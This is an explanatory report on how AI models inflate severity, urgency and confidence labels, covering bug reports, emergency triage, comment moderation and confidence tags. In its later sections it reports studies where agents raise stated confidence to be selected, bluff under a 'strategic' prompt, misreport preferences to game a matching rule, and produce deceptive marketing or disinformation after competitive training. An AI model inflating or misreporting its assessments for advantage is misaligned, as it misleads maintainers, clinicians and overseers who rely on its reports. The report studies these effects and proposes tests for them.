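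All but one of those reports had the label "low". Among the five that the maintainers accepted as vulnerabilities, there was little or no inflation. Across all the reports, counting "not a vulnerability" as zero, "low" as one and "medium" as two, the labels were 0.91 of a step too high on average. Nearly all of this came from reports of vulnerabilities that the maintainers did not accept as such.

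Anthropic's severity scale has no rating below "low" for a real bug that doesn't affect security. A lack of security impact is also the hardest conclusion to establish from code alone, because the agent would have to show that no attacker could use the bug. Low CVSS scores are hard to establish from code for the same reason.

Calling a bug a vulnerability creates extra work. A project usually handles a vulnerability in private, prepares an advisory and tells users to upgrade, whereas it can fix an ordinary bug in public whenever somebody has time. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) criticises OSS Scanner for shifting the job of checking findings onto maintainers, and notes that curl had decided 19 of the first 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities. Projects have to sign up for the service, however, so curl's maintainers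 had agreed to do this checking. A project that wants its bugs found may still benefit from reports of 36 real bugs, even if they are mislabelled as vulnerabilities.

### Inflation by the model and by the submitter

An inflated severity label on a security report may come from the model, the person who submitted the report, or both. People who submit reports to bounty platforms often earn more for severe flaws, so they may have an AI system write the report and then raise the severity themselves. The maintainer sees only the final label and can't tell from it who inflated the severity.

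The Huntr test shows how inflation can pass from a human author to the model that rates the report. In the report on overwriting files, the author mentioned the login keys, and the models treated that remark as established damage. In the e-mail report, the author did not claim account takeover, so Opus inferred it independently. When another model rewrote the reports to separate the author's claims from the evidence, Opus's score fell on three of them, which suggests that the original wording caused part of the inflation.

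A submitter's exaggeration can also carry over into the reference standard. Feng and colleagues measured inflation in the models' scores against labels that researchers had helped to negotiate. The true inflation was larger than measured if researchers pushed some of those labels up, and smaller if vendors talked some of them down.

Anthropic's ledger avoids much of this problem. According to Anthropic, it records the severity that Claude assigned when it first analysed a finding, before any outside review. No bounty hunter has a part in that rating, so a gap between Claude's rating and a firm's must come from the model, its instructions or the firm. When a firm has reviewed a finding, it also writes the report that goes to the maintainer, so Claude's original rating may never influence the maintainer.

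A flaw's title can suggest a higher severity than its label. Anthropic's dashboard lists a flaw in Exim, a mail server, as medium, but its title ends in "Code Execution", so anyone who reads only the title will expect something worse.

### What developers do with the ratings

A rough comparison using Anthropic's figures from May suggests that maintainers fix the highly rated findings first. They had received 1,596 reports, 530 of them about flaws rated high or critical, and had fixed 75 of those 530, or 14%. Help Net Security counted 97 fixes in all, which leaves 22 fixes among the other 1,066 reports, or 2%.

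Maintainers fixed more of the highly rated findings, which could be because of the ratings or because those findings were better checked. An outside firm or the maintainer rated most of the 530 highly rated findings, whereas about 950 of the other reports went out without any independent check, at the maintainers' request. The difference therefore doesn't show that maintainers trusted Claude's labels.

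The low number of fixes doesn't show that the labels were inflated either. By November, maintainers had received 5,087 reports and patched 629 of the flaws, according to Anthropic's dashboard. VulnCheck's figure of 217 is the number the ledger marks as fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's data and found that only part of it holds up. The public figures also leave out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes, which they would have needed however accurate the ratings were.

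Companies that scan their own code have fixed vulnerabilities faster than open-source projects. In May, Anthropic reported that customers of Claude Security, its tool for scanning a company's code and proposing fixes, had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to these companies repairing their own software, while most open-source fixes depend on volunteers.

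Developers run the same automated code review many times, so inconsistent severity ratings cause a problem that doesn't arise with a single report to a maintainer. Tenable, a security company, reports in *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* that the number of findings and their severity rankings varied by as much as 30% between runs. Conventional scanners give the same result every time. If a company blocks any software change that has a "critical" finding, the same code might fail one scan and pass the next. A developer who has seen that happen has a reason to rerun the scan before reading the finding.

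## Urgency and confidence ratings by AI in medicine and moderation

The tendency toward inflated ratings in security only partly extends to other fields. In emergency triage, AI models tend to rate mild cases too high and the most serious ones too low, and the same model can overrate urgency in one set of patients and underrate it in another. Comment moderation looks more like security, since models flag far more comments than human raters do.

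### Emergency triage on real visits

Nedos and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, on 39,375 visits to a hospital in Thessaloniki. Physicians had assigned each patient an ESI level on arrival. Seven models received each patient's age, symptoms and any recorded vital signs, and chose a level.

| Model | Same level as the physician | Average levels too urgent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 59% | 0.22 |
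| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44% | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 40% | 0.15 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 40% | 0.26 |
| Qwen 3 | 37% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4 | 34% | 0.74 |

All seven models inflated urgency, but over-triage and under-triage partly cancel out in these averages. GPT-5 Instant has the smallest average error, yet it disagreed with the physicians on about 60% of patients. If each of those errors was by one level, it rated about 37% of patients too high and 22% too low. It also predicted admission for fewer than a quarter of the patients whom the physicians admitted. Qwen predicted admission for about 79% of those patients, but also for about 43% of the patients who didn't need it.

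Three smaller studies make it possible to separate the two errors. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) used 236 visits to a Hong Kong hospital, re-rated by senior nurses. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 US visits and 580 South Korean ones. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2025) gave models transcripts of 1,057 conversations between Korean triage nurses and patients. The table shows results with a plain prompt, as shares of all patients.

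| Patients | Model | Rated too urgent | Rated not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, 236 visits | DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 2% |
| US, 1,000 visits | GPT-4o | 11% | 32% |
| | o3-mini | 8% | 43% |
| South Korea, 580 visits | GPT-4o | 35% | 13% |
| | o3-mini | 21% | 18% |
| South Korea, 1,057 conversations | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 7% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 16% | 13% |
| | DeepSeek V3 | 12% | 26% |
| | GPT-4o | 8% | 36% |
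| | DeepSeek R1 | 8% | 44% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 23% |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9% | 64% |

The Hong Kong figures count only errors that put a case in the wrong broad band (immediate, urgent or non-urgent), and the conversation figures count only errors between urgent and non-urgent.

GPT-4o's urgency ratings were too high for the 580 Korean patients and too low for the US patients. This may be partly because experts had reviewed the Korean reference labels, whereas the US labels were the nurses' first assessments.

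The conversation study left out the two most urgent levels, because asking patients at those levels for consent would have delayed their treatment. As a result, 72% of the remaining patients were at the highest level the models could choose, and for those patients the only possible error was to rate them too low. That makes under-triage look more common than it would be among all patients. It doesn't explain why Gemini 2.0 Flash rated 64% of the patients too low and Gemini 2.5 Pro 7%, since all the models rated the same conversations.

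Under-triage by the nurses may also explain some of the apparent over-triage. Emergency physicians re-rated 50 of the conversations and disagreed with the nurse about four, all of which the nurse had rated too low. The physicians who re-graded Sentinel's ratings of home readings also found human labels that were too low.

AI triage tools in primary care also tend to overstate urgency. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found over-triage rates of 8% to 29% and a lower but overlapping range of 2% to 17% for under-triage.

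### Where models rate too low

*EQUITRIAGE* (2026) audited five models and found that all of them used level 1, the most urgent ESI level, too rarely. Gemini 3 Flash gave it to 1.6% of patients, compared with 16.8% in the human ratings, and put 78% of the true level 1 patients at level 2.

A level 2 patient still counts as high-risk, so that error may delay care by only minutes, though even a short delay matters for someone who has stopped breathing. Larger errors also occur. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) tested triage tools meant for patients, and one tool rated 45% of level 1 patients as level 3 or less urgent.

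ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, was less accurate at both ends of the urgency scale than in the middle. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it on cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. Among cases with one right answer, it under-triaged in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies and over-triaged in 83 of 128 responses about patients who could have stayed at home. The average error in such a test therefore depends heavily on how many mild and grave cases it includes.

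The emergency result comes from only two conditions, an asthma attack and a diabetic crisis, and the asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The tool made no such errors in 128 further responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. It seems to recognise well-known emergencies but miss those that depend on how the illness will progress. In the asthma case, it identified rising carbon dioxide in the patient's blood as an early sign of trouble, but then cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences.

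Newer models do better, at least on written cases. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems in August 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. The systems recognised 93% to 100% of the emergencies. For patients who could safely stay at home, they gave the right advice in only 52% to 88% of responses, and all of those errors were over-triage because staying at home was the lowest level. However, the test used fifty vignettes from one specialty, half of them emergencies, and tidy written cases are easier to triage than patients in a crowded waiting room.

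On respiratory questions, the newer models still under-triaged some high-risk cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports rates of 8% for ChatGPT-5.5, 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1.

Two tests of triage in mental health found opposite tendencies. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots made 786 errors, and 763 of them rated the urgency too high. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, all three models rated urgency too low (10% to 22%) more often than too high (8% to 11%).

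### A patient's history

The same model can overrate urgency for some patients in a clinic and underrate it for others, depending on what it knows about each one. Gupta, Kumar and Dang (2026), in *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization*, invented 368 outpatients for a public hospital in Jabalpur, India. They gave 120 of them a medical history that made mild symptoms dangerous. One man, for example, reported a mild headache and dizziness six months after a brief stroke-like attack.

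Claude Sonnet raised the urgency of 118 of these 120 patients (98.3%) above what the symptoms alone suggested. Among the other 248, it rated 24.6% too low and 6.5% too high. Most of the underrated patients were rated "low" instead of "medium", which Gupta and colleagues consider clinically defensible.

The 98.3% is less informative than it looks because every history in the test contained a hidden danger. A model that raised the urgency rating of every patient with a medical record would have scored 100%. A fair test would also include patients whose old illnesses had nothing to do with their present complaint, and count how many of their ratings the model raised.

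Gupta and colleagues also simulated the clinic's queue, using a program that imitated the model's ratings and made some waiting patients deteriorate at random. The "high" group grew from 36 patients under fixed rules to about 178, and its average wait rose from one minute to 52. Patients rated "high" were therefore no longer seen quickly, even if every upgrade was correct.

### Comments that say "you"

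In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) compared seven language models with crowd raters on comments under news articles. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of its raters had called it toxic, and 7.6% of the 1.25 million comments met that threshold. When the models decided for themselves what was toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 22%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 27% of a smaller sample, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, flagged 57%.

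Yue and Vance then removed this general excess by limiting each model to its highest-rated comments, and to the same number the crowd had flagged. A second error remained. Among comments the crowd considered harmless, the models flagged those with four or more second-person words (such as "you" and "your") 3.3 to 5.1 times as often as those with none.

Haiku labeled the comment "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but did not label the same sentence toxic when it used "they". Using its own threshold, Haiku flagged 51% of the harmless comments with four or more such words and 12% of those with none. A single human rater flagged 10% and 6% of these groups, respectively.

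The word "you" itself causes some of Haiku's false flags, though evidently not all of them. When Yue and Vance replaced "you" with "they" in harmless replies deep in a thread, the flag rate fell from 28% to 20%. Among comments that no rater had objected to in any way, the rate rose from 8% to 43% as second-person words increased. Both findings count against the explanation that comments aimed at somebody really are ruder and the raters missed it.

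This kind of error is harder to correct than a uniform upward shift. Suppose a model scores toxicity from 0 to 100 and a site flags comments above 50. An insult about a politician should score 55, and a friendly reply to another reader should score 40. If the model adds 20 points to everything, the two comments score 75 and 60, and raising the threshold to 70 corrects the error. If it adds 20 points only to comments that contain the word "you", the insult scores 55 and the friendly reply 60, so any threshold that flags the insult also flags the reply.

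An error tied to a cue can also create a trend that doesn't exist. Second-person words are more common deep in a thread, appearing in 23% of harmless comments that open a thread and 61% of those six or more replies down. The share of toxic comments falls by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply according to the crowd's labels, but rises by 0.93 points according to Haiku's. Anyone relying on Haiku would therefore conclude that threads get more toxic as they go on.

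Errors that affect all comments equally can't reverse which group looks more toxic. Suppose 10% of opening comments and 6% of deep replies are toxic, and a model catches 80% of toxic comments while wrongly flagging 20% of harmless ones in both groups. It will flag 26% of opening comments and 23.6% of deep replies. Both figures are far too high, and the difference has shrunk from 4 points to 2.4, but opening comments still have the higher rate.

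The false trend among replies grew when Haiku was also given the comment each reply responded to. A model can also match human labels well overall and still get the trend wrong. When Haiku rated comments from 0 to 100 and flagged as many as the crowd did, its flags matched the crowd's better than those of Google's Gemma 3 27B, but only Gemma got the direction of the trend right.

### Confidence tags

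The usual summary of how far confidence tags stray from results is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, one groups an agent's claims by stated confidence, finds the gap between stated confidence and the share that proved right in each group, ignores whether the gap is positive or negative, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the groups:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{right}_b-\text{stated}_b\right|$$

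Here $n_b$ is the number of claims in group $b$, and $n$ is the number of claims in all.

Suppose an agent finishes 200 programming tasks. It is 90% confident about 100 of them and 60% confident about the rest, and 75 tasks in each group succeed. The gap is 15 percentage points in both groups, so the ECE is 15 points, even though the agent's average confidence equals its success rate of 75%. ECE also doesn't show the direction of an error, so an agent that is underconfident by 15 points on every task gets the same ECE as one that is overconfident by 15 points.

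The ECE also depends on how the tasks are grouped. Putting all 200 tasks into one group, "50% to 100% confident", would give an ECE of zero, while very small groups tend to inflate it. If a perfectly calibrated agent labels ten claims 70% confident, the share that are correct will differ from 70% by about 11 points on average, by chance alone. An ECE calculated from a few dozen tasks can therefore make a well-calibrated agent look poorly calibrated.

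DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found overconfidence in about two thirds of their tests, but they inferred it from how often models escalated short predictions to a human. Their result doesn't show how much to trust an agent that has worked on a program for a day and reports that it is 95% sure the program works.

Repeating a question can also reveal overconfidence. In *AcuityBench*, Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 217 medical cases that had divided panels of five emergency physicians on urgency. They asked each of 12 models about every case five times. The models' answers generally varied less than the physicians' did, so someone who asked a model again would often not learn that qualified people disagree.

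### What pushes ratings up or down

Whether models rate urgency too high or too low seems to depend largely on which facts are missing. People who report bugs want to show that a flaw is dangerous, and tend to leave out facts that would make it less so. Patients often leave out facts that would make their case more urgent. In the Korean conversations, the three best models made the same mistake in 62 cases, rating urgency too low in 36 of them. Twelve of those 36 patients had been referred by an outpatient clinic or another hospital, which the transcript didn't mention. In another 13 of the 62 cases, the patient had a minor injury and the models rated it too high after somebody mentioned pain or bleeding. The word "you" had a roughly similar effect in the moderation study.

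Supplying missing facts moves urgency ratings in the expected direction. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues* reports that GPT-5.2 under-triaged 80% fewer simulated patients when it also received their conversations. For mild cases, the missing facts are reassuring. When ChatGPT Health knew only the symptoms and history of patients who could stay at home, it over-triaged them in 95% of its responses, compared with 34% when it also had examination findings and test results. Test results did not improve its ratings of the two emergencies that it repeatedly missed.

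The form of the answer also affects urgency ratings. Linzmayer and colleagues gave 527 clear cases to the same 12 models twice, once asking for one of four urgency levels and once letting the model reply as it would in a chat. Another model then judged which level each chat reply conveyed. In conversation, every model rated fewer cases too high and more cases too low. Claude Opus 4.7 rated 8% of cases too high and 7% too low when it had to choose a level, compared with 3% too high and 26% too low in conversation. A chat reply can include hedged advice, such as seeing a doctor this week but going to the emergency department if things get worse, and that may read as a lower level. Half of these cases were emergencies, so there was plenty of room for ratings to fall. Security agents nearly always have to choose a label, which may be one reason their ratings run high.

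Instructions can reverse the direction of the errors. Lee, Jung and colleagues tried a longer prompt that included three examples and told the models to avoid under-triage when in doubt. Gemini 2.5 Flash had missed 32% of urgent patients and overrated 11% of the others. With the new prompt, it missed 11% and overrated 67%. Its accuracy stayed at about 74%, so the prompt had moved its threshold without improving its ability to distinguish urgent patients from others. Similarly, the 15 psychiatric chatbots ranked the cases in much the same order but used different cutoffs between levels.

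Local knowledge can improve a model's urgency ratings. When Wong and Wong gave DeepSeek-V3 the Hong Kong triage guidelines and similar past cases, over-triage fell from 29% to 13%, and under-triage, already below 2%, didn't rise.

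## What pushes an agent to rate too high

Missing facts explain only part of the inflation in AI labels. Even when it had examination findings and test results, ChatGPT Health overrated the urgency for some patients who could have stayed at home.

An agent that labels a minor flaw "critical" may have misread the case, as the models in the Huntr test did when they scored harm that a flaw only made possible. Training may instead have given it a habit of rating such flaws high, or it may rate them high because people read "critical" findings but not "low" ones.

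Each explanation calls for a different remedy. An agent that misreads cases needs better facts and the rules of the scale, which helped Wong and Wong's model. Better facts may not change a habit, so the developer has to change the training or, if the habit is steady, lower the agent's ratings afterwards. Neither remedy is reliable against strategic inflation, where the agent's labels depend on what they will get it. Such an agent can offset a fixed correction by rating even higher. It has no reason to inflate, though, if low labels bring it as much as high ones. "Strategic" here means that the labels respond to incentives, and doesn't imply that the agent intends to deceive anyone.

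### Unequal penalties

A developer can instil a habit of inflation by accident. Suppose a hospital trains an agent to report the probability $r$ that a patient is an emergency, and penalizes it by the square of its error. Because missed emergencies do so much harm, the hospital multiplies the penalty by $w$ whenever the patient really was an emergency. If the agent believes the probability is $p$, its expected penalty is

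$$wp(1-r)^2+(1-p)r^2$$

The penalty is lowest where its derivative with respect to $r$ is zero:

$$-2wp(1-r)+2(1-p)r=0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r=\frac{wp}{wp+1-p}$$

With equal penalties ($w=1$), the best report is simply $p$. With $w=10$, an agent that believes 20% does best by reporting $2/(2+0.8)$, or 71%.

| What the agent believes | What it reports when $w=10$ |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 5% | 34% |
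| 20% | 71% |
| 50% | 91% |
| 90% | 99% |

The formula multiplies the odds by $w$. If $w$ is 10, a belief of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, becomes odds of 10 to 4. Because all the odds are multiplied by the same number, the order of the queue stays the same. A reader who knows $w$ can divide the odds by it to recover the agent's belief, but one who doesn't will act far too often. For example, a ward that checks every patient rated above 5% would end up checking everyone whom the agent believes to be above about 0.5%.

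The algebra is certain, but it applies only to agents whose developers used such a reward. The triage and security studies tested finished models, so they can't show whether unequal penalties in training caused the inflation they found. A heavy penalty for missed emergencies is also hard to reconcile with the *EQUITRIAGE* audit, in which all five models used the most urgent level too rarely.

### Graders who prefer an assured answer

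Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers blame the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while admitting doubt earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting doubt. The tenth gave some, but might still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained made-up facts.

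This argument explains guessing better than it explains inflated labels. A test that marks only the answer gives the same point to an agent that is 95% confident and to one that is 55% confident, so it gives agents no reason to report higher confidence. A test that marks each severity rating as right or wrong doesn't reward inflated ratings either. An agent that thinks a flaw is 30% likely to be low, 45% medium and 25% high does best by answering "medium". In the Huntr reports, "medium" was the most common band, yet most of the models put too many flaws in "high".

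The pressure is more direct if the grader reads the whole response and favors confident wording. Developers often train models on the preferences of human raters, or on those of a reward model, a second model that predicts what raters would prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a review, states that this training "rewards confident responses regardless of correctness". This claim doesn't quantify the effect.

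Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts of GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The probabilities GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice answers matched how often those answers were right before this training, but matched less well afterwards. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the charts can't show how much of the change came from the graders' preferences rather than other effects of the training.

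A later model was also overconfident without any obvious incentive. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) gave the open model gpt-oss-120b multiple-choice mathematics questions and simply asked how confident it was. Its average confidence was 82% and its accuracy was 73%. The gap is consistent with a habit from training, though the model may also have misjudged how hard the questions were.

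The claim that grading trains agents to inflate severity is still an inference, because nobody seems to have published a controlled test of it. Such a test would give a grader the same bug report twice, once marked "medium" and once marked "critical", and compare the scores.

### Prompts and scores that reward serious findings

Instructions can change the labels models assign, as Lee, Jung and colleagues found when they told models to avoid under-triage. The evidence is weaker in security. Garrity plausibly suggests that the prompt contributed to Claude's high ratings, but he didn't test this by running the same search with a severity scale in the prompt.

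A benchmark can create a similar pressure if developers train or choose models by its score. Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, compared five models on 150 code reviews. They used the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of real bugs found:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{real bugs found}}{2\times\text{real bugs found}+\text{false findings}+\text{bugs missed}}$$

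They also calculated a severity-weighted version in which a critical finding counts four times, a high one twice, a medium one once and a low one half. Whether that rewards inflation depends on whether the weights come from the severity the model gave each finding or the severity listed for each bug in the reference answers. Kumar and colleagues don't specify which they used.

An agent's choice of severity label matters a great deal. Suppose the code contains three medium-severity bugs. An agent finds one, misses two and reports one that doesn't exist. It could label both findings "medium" or both "critical".

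| Source of the weights | Score with "medium" labels | Score with "critical" labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reference severity, with false findings counted once | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Reference severity for real bugs, agent's label for false findings | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Agent's label for all its findings | 0.40 | 0.57 |

Under the last rule, the agent gains 0.17 without finding anything new. The same move lowers its score under the middle rule, because a false finding counts for more when its rating is exaggerated. Even a benchmark that takes its weights from the reference answers needs a rule for weighting false findings, because they have no counterpart there.

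The weighting also reversed the ranking of two Claude models. Haiku 4.5 beat Sonnet 4.6 on the ordinary F1 score, 0.365 to 0.343, but lost on the weighted one, 0.485 to 0.543. A developer who picks a model by the weighted score should check the scoring code first. Kumar and colleagues tested models but didn't train any, so their study can't show that such a score makes an agent inflate its ratings.

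### Exaggeration in the training text

Language models first learn by predicting text, so they learn about severity partly from how people write about flaws and illnesses. Kalai and colleagues note that models reproduce factual errors from their training text and that later training corrects some of them. If published reports overstate severity, a model could learn to exaggerate even if nobody rewards it for doing so.

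Bounties and the convention of rating for the worst case push some published severity ratings up. Even accurate reports could mislead a model, because people write more about serious problems than about trivial ones. Suppose 10% of flaws are critical, but half of all articles about flaws cover critical ones. A model that learned perfectly from those articles would predict that half of all flaws are critical.

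Copying Huntr's labels can't explain this by itself, though, because most of the models used "high" more often than those labels did. Either the models had learned from sources that give higher ratings than Huntr, or something else also raised their ratings. Finding out would require comparing a model's errors with the reports in its training text, which developers of leading models generally keep private.

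### Bounties and sales

Because an AI agent doesn't collect the bounty for a severe flaw, the money can affect its labels only through its operator. The operator may ask for severe findings in the prompt, keep whichever model produces the most of them, or change the label by hand before submitting the report.

The closest thing to an experiment is curl's decision to stop paying for reports. According to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, the project ended its rewards and left the bounty platform HackerOne at the same time, then returned about a month later, still without paying. In April 2026, Stenberg wrote that junk reports were no longer a problem. More reports were arriving than before, and the share that proved to be real vulnerabilities had passed its 2024 level.

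The junk reports didn't come back when curl returned to the platform, which suggests that the money had mattered more than the ease of submitting. But maintainers of other projects saw AI-written reports improve in the same months, so better models may explain much of the change. Stenberg's account is also about worthless reports rather than severity labels, and a real flaw with an exaggerated rating wouldn't have counted as junk.

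Agents can inflate severity even when no bounty is at stake. Most of the 45 reports that Anthropic's scanner sent to curl presented ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities, although nobody stood to earn a reward from them.

GitHub has kept its programme open and now makes exaggeration harder. Submitters must include a working demonstration of the attack and its concrete effect on security. Reporting a type of problem that GitHub has already ruled out may lower their standing on HackerOne.

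Companies that sell scanning tools have an interest in high ratings, because customers and journalists can count critical findings more easily than they can check them. Any effect on the labels is speculative. A vendor also loses customers if its alarms keep proving false, and Anthropic itself published the figures showing how many of Mythos's high ratings reviewers had lowered.

### Competing for an audience

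Competition can make a model exaggerate even if its instructions forbid it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each write competing sales pitches for the same product. Twenty simulated customers, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between the pitches, and El and Zou trained each model on the ones that won. In a second method, they also trained the model to predict the customers' comments. They repeated both methods with campaign statements for voters and posts about news articles for social media users.

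A larger model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for misconduct. The table gives the share of messages in which it found some.

| Type of misconduct | Model | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | Qwen | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| | Llama | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | Qwen | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
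| | Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | Qwen | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| | Llama | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

The paper's abstract reports these changes as relative increases, which sound larger. The "188.6% more disinformation" that came with a 7.5% gain in engagement is a rise from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different training methods. Llama's posts became more accurate under both methods, so competition doesn't always have this effect.

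One post comes close to an inflated severity rating. A news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and a model trained on comments and winning posts wrote that 80 people had died. A single example can't show that training generally pushes such figures upward, and El and Zou didn't test severity or urgency labels.

Real people shared at least some of the artificial audience's preferences. In 925 comparisons of Llama's product descriptions, they chose the trained model's version 56% of the time.

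The misconduct in this study looks more like a habit than a strategy. El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, but the training reinforced whatever outputs had won. If developers trained a bug-finding agent on which of its reports maintainers opened first, it could learn in the same way to write "critical" too often. Promising the agent that its low-severity reports will be read wouldn't undo the habit, because the training would already have happened.

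### Misreporting to gain resources

A shortage may push an agent to overstate its need. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), AI agents ran businesses and traded with one another. When an agent's stock was in the lowest quarter for its run, the odds that it sent a misaligned message were 1.58 times as high. With two other models judging the messages, the ratio fell to 1.36 and 1.31, and chance could explain either result. An agent short of stock depends on others for supplies, so it may have misstated things to get them. It may also have skipped its usual checks under pressure, and the study's results don't show which explanation is right.

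*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) studied agents that rank the partners they would like. The "Boston mechanism" gives priority to agents who ranked a partner first, so an agent can do better by hiding its real favourite if that favourite is too popular. Agents that misreported their rankings under this system mostly got better matches, while misreporting under a system that is harder to manipulate often left them worse off. The agents could therefore exploit a simple rule, at least when they knew everyone's preferences. However, they misreported their preferences, not how badly they needed something.

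The clearest evidence of strategic inflation is for confidence labels. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six AI agents compete on each of 200 web searches. Each agent proposed material and stated its confidence that the material was relevant, and the system used only the two agents that stated the highest confidence. The researchers then kept the material and the evidence fixed and asked each agent for its confidence again under different payoffs.

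| What the agents stood to gain | Average rise in confidence, compared with simply asking again | Agents below the cutoff that moved above it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0% |
| A reward for being selected | 22 points | 96% |
| The same reward, plus a score for accuracy | 7 points | 52% |

Only the payoffs changed, while the models and the evidence stayed the same, so neither a misreading nor a fixed habit can explain these differences. The accuracy score reduced the inflation but didn't remove it, because being selected was worth at least as much as the largest expected loss of accuracy points.

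In another version, Zhou and colleagues gave the agents a tool that calculated the expected payoff of every number they could report, without recommending one. This let the agents see how much they could gain by inflating. With the selection reward and accuracy score both in place, 75% of the agents below the cutoff then moved above it.

Zhou and colleagues also simulated database failures in which six specialist agents competed for two places on a list of cases to escalate. A program chose the reports that maximized each agent's payoff, so the result shows what the incentives reward but not whether a language model would inflate urgency.

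Arghal and colleagues removed misjudgement in a different way, by telling a model its true chance of success. The model could signal high or low confidence to a user, who then either paid it to do the task or did it without the model. When the model was told it had a 15% chance, it claimed high confidence 56% of the time. Other versions of the prompt raised that to 62–86%, so the wording affected the result almost as much as anything else in the game.

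Arghal and colleagues then put gpt-oss-120b in the same position with the mathematics questions, without telling it the odds. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy doubled, from 9.6 percentage points when they simply asked for its confidence to 19.2 in the game. The labels also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The model's average confidence had been 28.5 points higher when it was right than when it was wrong, but in the game the difference was 13.9 points. Among answers it labelled 90% or higher, the share that were right fell from 87% to 74%.

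The game's prompt told the model to maximize its payoff, called it a "STRATEGIC agent" and said that such an agent's signal need not match the truth. The model was therefore following instructions when it bluffed, and the study doesn't show that an agent would bluff without them. An operator could give an agent similar instructions without the user seeing them.

No study seems to show a model raising a severity or urgency label because only high labels get read. Zhou and colleagues come closest, but they studied confidence and told the agents what selection was worth. Models might still inflate severity and urgency strategically, but a high label on a bug report or a patient isn't evidence that they do.

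Researchers could easily test whether an agent rates findings higher when only critical reports get read. They could give the same agent the same findings and severity rules twice, saying once that maintainers read every report and once that they read only the critical ones. Neither prompt would tell the agent to get its reports read. If the labels were higher in the second case, neither the facts nor the agent's training could explain the difference.

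## How labels lose information when raising them costs nothing

Exaggerated labels can lose information even when readers know how much an agent exaggerates. If an agent scores every flaw 1.5 points too high on CVSS, which stops at 10, flaws that deserve 8.5 and 9.5 both get 10. Readers can correct lower scores by subtracting 1.5, but they can't tell which of these two flaws is more severe.

Discounting also fails when senders exaggerate by different amounts, or when the reader doesn't know by how much.

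### What a discount can't undo

Suppose an agent rates 100 bugs on a four-step scale and puts each one a step too high, except for the critical ones, which can't go higher.

| True severity | Bugs | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | Medium |
| Medium | 30 | High |
| High | 20 | Critical |
| Critical | 10 | Critical |

If an agent labels every bug one level too high, a reader who knows this can correctly translate "medium" back to "low" and "high" back to "medium". But the 30 bugs labelled "critical" include both high and critical ones, so the reader can't tell which ten matter most. A fifth label above "critical" would solve this if the agent kept raising labels by exactly one level. If the agent instead uses whatever label gets its reports read, it will soon use the fifth one for everything.

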